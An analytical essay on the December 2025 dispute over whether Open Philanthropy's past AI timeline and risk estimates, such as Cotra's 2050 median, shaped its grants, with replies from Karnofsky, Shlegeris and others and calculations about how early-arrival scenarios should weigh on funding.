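In December 2025, while Coefficient Giving was expanding its AI grants, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI accused it of following a badly mistaken forecast for years. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he asked anyone with inside knowledge of the foundation to show he was wrong. Karnofsky replied at length, as did several researchers who had received the foundation's funding or knew its staff.

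Luke Muehlhauser had already complained in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he was encountering more and more misconceptions among effective altruists and LessWrong readers about what Open Philanthropy funded and why, especially in AI.

Most of the evidence in the December exchange comes from memory, and many of the people who gave it had a stake in the dispute. Open Philanthropy had funded Yudkowsky's institute in the past. Buck Shlegeris, who defended the foundation, runs Redwood Research, which received some of Open Philanthropy's largest AI grants. Karnofsky was defending his own decisions.

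### The charge

Yudkowsky wrote that people often asked him in private about effective altruism's record, and that he felt guilty answering without letting the other side respond. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had expected AGI too late and rated its danger too low. In his view, they had reached these beliefs by bad reasoning, let these beliefs determine the funding, and promoted them in public at the expense of saner ones.

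He gave two examples. Cotra's report put the median about 30 years away, and he remembered that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI even later. A report by Carlsmith on whether AI might seek power put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky recalled foundation staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the foundation's view. They told him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those premises, and should address them if it wanted money.

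He also said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the chance of ruin above 10 percent had real power over substantial grants, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that staff were free to disagree would not be enough, because an organisation can tolerate dissent that never affects its decisions.

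He also rejected the foundation's published 10 percent chance by 2036 as a defence. He compared it to a scene on a sinking steamship, where one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats and a man in a much more expensive suit stands up to announce a 10 percent chance that the ship will sink within the week.

### Whether 30 years was the foundation's view

One commenter had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and had seen some of the foundation's thinking up close. This researcher agreed with Yudkowsky about what the foundation believed. If the whole foundation had to be assigned a single view around 2020, the researcher thought a median of about 30 years and a 10 percent chance of ruin would be reasonable, though it would leave out a lot of detail.

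Others recalled individuals with shorter timelines. Shlegeris wrote that many staff had medians under 30 years. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalled a "timelines scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue that AI might be five years away. He said many others, including close advisers to people at the foundation, expected it in 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than the median in Cotra's report.

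In 2017 Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, to plot their probability of AGI over time. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle answer was 2034. Yudkowsky's charge against Oxford is wrong about this group, at least. These people did not run Open Philanthropy, so their answers are weak evidence about the people who controlled its money, but they show that a median in the 2030s was a respectable view three years before Cotra's report.

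Karnofsky's own figures fit Yudkowsky's memory of the leadership better. He said the view he published in November 2021, which gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060, described what he had thought for several years. That date is later than Cotra's median. He had also written that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 40 or 50 percent, but would struggle to see where anyone above 50 percent was coming from. By December 2025, he himself put the chance above 50 percent for a date as early as about 2031.

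He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. In his defence, he said he knew of very few people who had made comparably specific predictions that now looked better, though he credited Daniel Kokotajlo with one. Yudkowsky's record is hard to score. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but he called the bet not very serious. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on knowing in which direction her dates were wrong, they were too late.

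Cotra's forecast also can't yet be called wrong by her own definition of transformative AI. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that she defined it as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20 to 30 percent a year. His median for that was still around 2045. AGI could arrive well before such growth, so comparing her 2050 date with other people's dates for AGI exaggerates the disagreement.

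### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky mainly objected to the inference that a bad forecast had led to bad decisions. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he compared himself to a financial trader, who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge against unwanted risk, but puts much less work into estimating the full range of prices it might reach. He had tried to put only as much effort into forecasting as good decisions required, and to choose actions that would work across many plausible dates.

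He had seen a 10 to 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036 as plenty of reason for urgent action. While overseeing the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what it should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away, and whether it was already doing the most important things in each case.

Karnofsky also thought that doing what people with shorter timelines wanted would often have turned out worse. Many of those with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. Some had wanted to maximise the amount granted by generously funding anything that could plausibly absorb money. He did not wish the foundation had been more like that, even if AGI was now only a year away. He accepted that it might have made bad decisions, but said critics should specify which ones and why they were bad.

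Karnofsky said at the time, in 2016, that the chance of an early arrival raised AI's priority, which supports part of this account. The only evidence for the planning exercises is his own statement, and he cited no memo or grant that came out of them. The exercises are plausible, since a careful person in his job would do something similar, but they do not by themselves establish how much money was granted as a result.

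### The case for giving early scenarios extra weight

Shlegeris argued that the foundation's median was a poor guide to its grants. He said many staff focused on scenarios where AI came soon and was likely to be dangerous, because they thought it was easier to make a difference there. He believed that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with a risk above 10 percent and AI less than 30 years away. If the foundation had simply done whatever was best if AI was distant and fairly safe, he argued, its AI grants would have been very different. The former researcher at the Berkeley centre agreed about technical research, writing that a different median would have changed little because people nearly always want to act on shorter timelines than their own median.

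A small calculation, which nobody in the exchange made, gives an idea of how strong this preference has to be. Suppose a funder must choose between two grants. One helps only if AI arrives by 2036, and the other helps only if it arrives later. Let p be the chance that AI arrives by 2036. If it does, the early grant does k times as much good as the late grant would do in the opposite case. The early grant is then the better choice when

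p × k > 1 − p, or k > (1 − p)/p

| Chance of arrival by 2036 | Who gave this figure | Smallest k that favours the early grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Karnofsky in 2016, as a minimum | 9 |
| 15% | Cotra in 2020 | 5.7 |
| 35% | Cotra in August 2022 | 1.9 |
| 50% | Anyone with a median of 2036 | 1 |

Under Cotra's 2020 forecast, early scenarios had to be nearly six times as easy to influence as late ones. If returns are logarithmic, this condition holds when donors would have spent less than about a sixth as much before an early arrival of transformative AI as before a late one. That is plausible because the field was tiny in 2020 and growing, though Forethought's argument for the value of later scenarios makes it less certain.

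Many real grants help in both cases, which makes the date matter even less to the choice between them. Shlegeris's argument works well for choosing technical projects, but much less well for setting the size of the budget. The expected value of the early grant is proportional to p, so it is more than three times as high at 50 percent as at 15 percent. A funder might choose the same grant at either probability, but at 50 percent it should also make many more grants like it, take more money from other causes and save less.

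He supported his account mainly with Karnofsky's 2016 post, and said he had given evidence for only some of his claims. He did not sort the grants by the AI arrival date they were meant for. Few grant descriptions give a date, so anyone sorting them would have to guess at most of the dates.

### Preparing "just in case"

These replies did not change Yudkowsky's mind much. Returning to his ship analogy, he said that whether the man in the suit helped depended on what would have happened without him. He suspected that Open Philanthropy believed even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without the foundation, but he doubted this. He thought it was ChatGPT that finally made people pay attention, and that the foundation's influence was strongly harmful from then on.

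Shlegeris observed that the facts he had offered were apparently not the ones Yudkowsky's view depended on. He also rejected the comparison, saying that to match Open Philanthropy, the man in the suit would have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

Yudkowsky then argued that such preparation might be worthless. He imagined a funder who tells applicants that AI is probably many years away and won't kill everyone, but offers to pay them to write papers "just in case". He said the resulting papers tend to do more harm than good. Shlegeris called the imagined funder's view a poor description of what the staff had thought.

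Most of the disagreement is over whether a funder who gives AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036 would support the same work as one who expects it by then. If so, the median hardly matters to the grants. Both funders would probably support work that is useful on either timeline, such as a study of how language models work inside or a computing cluster for safety researchers. They are more likely to disagree about projects that make sense only if time is short, such as a campaign to persuade a government to act within five years, or a new organisation led by inexperienced people because nobody better is available. A funder who thinks early arrival unlikely can turn these down and wait for better projects.

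Yudkowsky did not name a harmful paper that the foundation had funded, nor did Shlegeris name a grant that someone who thought advanced AI was far off would have refused. The foundation's 2022 grants paid for both five-year doctorates and much shorter training in alignment research, which is consistent with a funder preparing for AI to arrive either soon or much later.

Yudkowsky first asked whether people with shorter timelines had any power over money. If Shlegeris is right about the staff, they did, although he said more about which scenarios staff worked on than about their median timelines. By the end, Yudkowsky was arguing about a separate question, whether the resulting work was any good.

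### What grantees thought the funder wanted to hear

One participant asked how a funder's attitude could make the work of sincere researchers harmful. Yudkowsky thought that the funder chooses people whose views it likes, and that researchers know, perhaps without admitting it, which conclusions will keep them funded. He had no estimate of how much each cause contributed.

As evidence, he said that superforecasters hired by a grantmaker had given AI a 1 percent chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Another commenter looked up what seemed to be the source and found that the superforecasters had put the chance at 5 percent or more.

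A stronger objection was that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have given much higher numbers than these forecasters did. Cotra's report predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025, but in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and only $300 million in 2050.

Yudkowsky replied that a funder can signal that it wants only one kind of disagreement, and gave the prizes in the AI Worldviews Contest as an example. He conceded that the forecasters might have been honest but wrong. His theory is very hard to test if it explains both forecasters who agree with the funder and those who disagree.

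Yudkowsky remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling MIRI exactly which beliefs to address, but the former researcher at the Berkeley centre remembered once asking someone from the foundation for their opinion on a question and being refused. The person did not want grantees to fit their work to the foundation's beliefs. The researcher found this frustrating and argued. Both memories may be accurate, since the foundation had many staff and they did not all behave alike.

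Once Cotra's report was public, keeping quiet in meetings could only partly limit its influence. Scott Alexander, reviewing it in *Biological Anchors* before ChatGPT came out, joked that for an "informal" document it was long, at 169 pages, and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. An applicant who read that had a reason to take the 2050s estimate seriously, whether or not the grantmakers used the report. This part of Yudkowsky's complaint could hold even if the median controlled no grants. But nobody in the exchange identified a researcher who had changed their work because of it.

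### The 2016 grant to MIRI

One commenter cited the foundation's first grant to MIRI as evidence of another motive. The commenter had heard that the academics foundation staff interviewed about funding AI research all dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that the staff came to fear for their own credibility. The commenter also said that, according to its published explanation of the grant, the foundation could have given between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send.

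Shlegeris answered that a funder can want others to take an organisation more seriously without wanting to be seen taking it seriously. This distinction does not establish which of these Open Philanthropy wanted in 2016.

The story about the academics is hearsay. The published explanation would be much better evidence, because the foundation wrote it at the time, but the figures here come from the commenter's summary of it. Even if the summary is right, the explanation concerns reputation, not arrival dates. The foundation made the grant four years before Cotra drafted her report, so her median could not have determined its size.

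The grant better supports Yudkowsky's wider complaint that the people most alarmed about AI had little power over the money. According to the commenter, the foundation withheld up to $1 million from such a group for the sake of appearances. However, it kept funding MIRI and renewed its support in 2019.

### What a median of 2035 would have changed

If the foundation's leaders had believed in 2020 that there were even odds of transformative AI by 2035, the clearest difference should have been in the pace of spending. Under the simple formula, which assumes a constant yearly chance of transformative AI, the best rate would have been 4.5 percent of the fund a year instead of 2.3 percent.

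Because grantees and staff were scarce, the first effect would have been more hiring and more new organisations in 2020. Karnofsky's objection to rushing grants is sound, but it doesn't apply here because a funder can build up its staff early and still turn down weak proposals.

In 2021 Cotra thought that moving the forecast from 2050 to 2032 would affect the foundation's priorities, but in 2022 she doubted that her own ten-year change had much practical effect. The first change is nearly twice as large, which may partly explain why her answers differ.

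Karnofsky's 2023 budgeting method is stronger evidence. It took no account of arrival dates, so Cotra's median did not, strictly speaking, set the pace of spending. But under a 20-year plan that began in 2022, nearly half of the original longtermist capital would still be unspent in 2035, and under a 50-year plan about 92 percent would be. Leaders who really expected AI by 2035 would hardly have chosen a plan with even odds of leaving that much money unspent when AI arrived. Karnofsky may well have prepared for AI to arrive in three or five years when he chose grants, but there is little sign of this in how much he saved.

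An earlier median would probably have changed the areas funded less. Most of the technical grants make sense with either median. For example, a student who began a five-year doctorate in 2020 would finish ten years before 2035. An earlier date would not have settled Muehlhauser's doubts about which policies would help. Karnofsky said the people with the shortest timelines would have moved money from policy to alignment research. He thought that would have been a mistake, but the foundation never tried it, so there is no result to compare.

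Yudkowsky's case is strongest on public advocacy. In an interview from before the dispute, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said that the foundation was held back partly because few people saw the world as it did, and that he wanted to give people something to read. The material he gave them put even odds on transformative AI by about 2060. Shlegeris replied that the foundation had used its reputation to encourage people to plan for AI within 30 years, but agreed that this did not contradict Yudkowsky's claim about which views it had promoted. The former researcher at the Berkeley centre thought that the foundation published its reports to improve the debate, and did not recall many advocacy projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

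Karnofsky and Cotra did make public statements of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for, though they came late. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Cotra published her 2040 median the same month. Both statements came before ChatGPT's release, but Yudkowsky had already said that forum posts by mid-level staff would not count, and he found Karnofsky's range unhelpful.

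Cotra's report also helped at least one person argue for much earlier dates. Kokotajlo said he had replaced the numbers in her spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the method. He wrote that if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people are choosing the date by intuition and then finding numbers to fit. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

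Even if the foundation's median had been 2035, it might not have said so publicly. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI or advised it. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous.
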